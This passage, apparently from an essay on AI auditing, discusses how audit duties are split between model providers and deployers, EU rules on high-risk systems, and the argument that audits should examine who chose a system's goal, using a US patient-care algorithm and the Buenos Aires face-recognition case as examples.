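Raman and colleagues therefore propose different duties for providers and deployers. Providers would disclose which businesses use their models and for what, and pay for research into how bias carries over from a model to the products built on it. Deployers would collect information about users' social groups, with privacy safeguards, and explain how they personalise responses. They would also test their systems before and after release, using real and artificial data, and let outsiders test them.

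An auditor with a list of a vendor's customers could check whether they all reject the same people, as happened to some of pymetrics' applicants. The list would also make it harder for companies to blame each other. When a hiring chatbot discriminates, the employer can say the model was biased and the provider can say the employer misused it. At present, an outsider may not know which model the employer used.

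The deployer may be the party least able to audit the system. Suppose a clinic in Nairobi builds an advice service on an American model. The clinic knows its patients and their languages, but it may have no statistician and no influence over the provider. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the same problem with the child-welfare model, which the government developed with an academic centre on another continent. When the documents, the training and the people affected are in different countries, each organisation can say that the duty to audit belongs to someone else.

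Under EU law, a company that turns a general system into a high-risk one, such as a hiring tool, becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and give the company enough access to test the system. But the original provider does not have to do this if it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. It could therefore avoid the duty by adding a sentence to its terms, leaving the customer without that help.

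### When the goal is the problem

All these rules take the purpose of the system for granted. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, object that an audit can give a bad policy a respectable appearance if the auditor never asks whether the policy is legitimate. They want every important audit to answer four questions:

- Who chose the goal, and what alternatives did they consider?
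- Who controls the data, the model and the contracts?
- Who benefits, and who bears the cost of mistakes?
- Can the people affected challenge a decision and get it corrected?

Their main example is an American system that selected patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, but hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones. Black patients therefore had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. According to a 2019 study in *Science*, replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

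The example supports their case less than it seems to. The researchers found the flaw by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score, which is an ordinary fairness test with a better ground truth. Nobody disputed that sick people should get care. Similarly, in much of the child-welfare case, protecting children was a reasonable goal, but the developers chose a poor proxy for it.

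Ragnedda and Ruiu's questions matter more when people dispute the goal. Buenos Aires used face recognition to find fugitives, and the law allowed searches only for people on an official list. After civil society groups challenged the system in court, technical examinations found that it had been used to search for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the list. Equal accuracy across ethnic groups wouldn't have made those searches lawful.

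An auditor has no authority to decide what a government should want, and two honest auditors could disagree about it. Ragnedda and Ruiu would add their questions to existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews rather than create a new regulator, and they would let affected communities influence a system's goals before anyone uses it. An auditor could then report who chose the goal and who objected, and leave the decision to a legislature or a court. In Buenos Aires, a judge declared the system unconstitutional in 2022.
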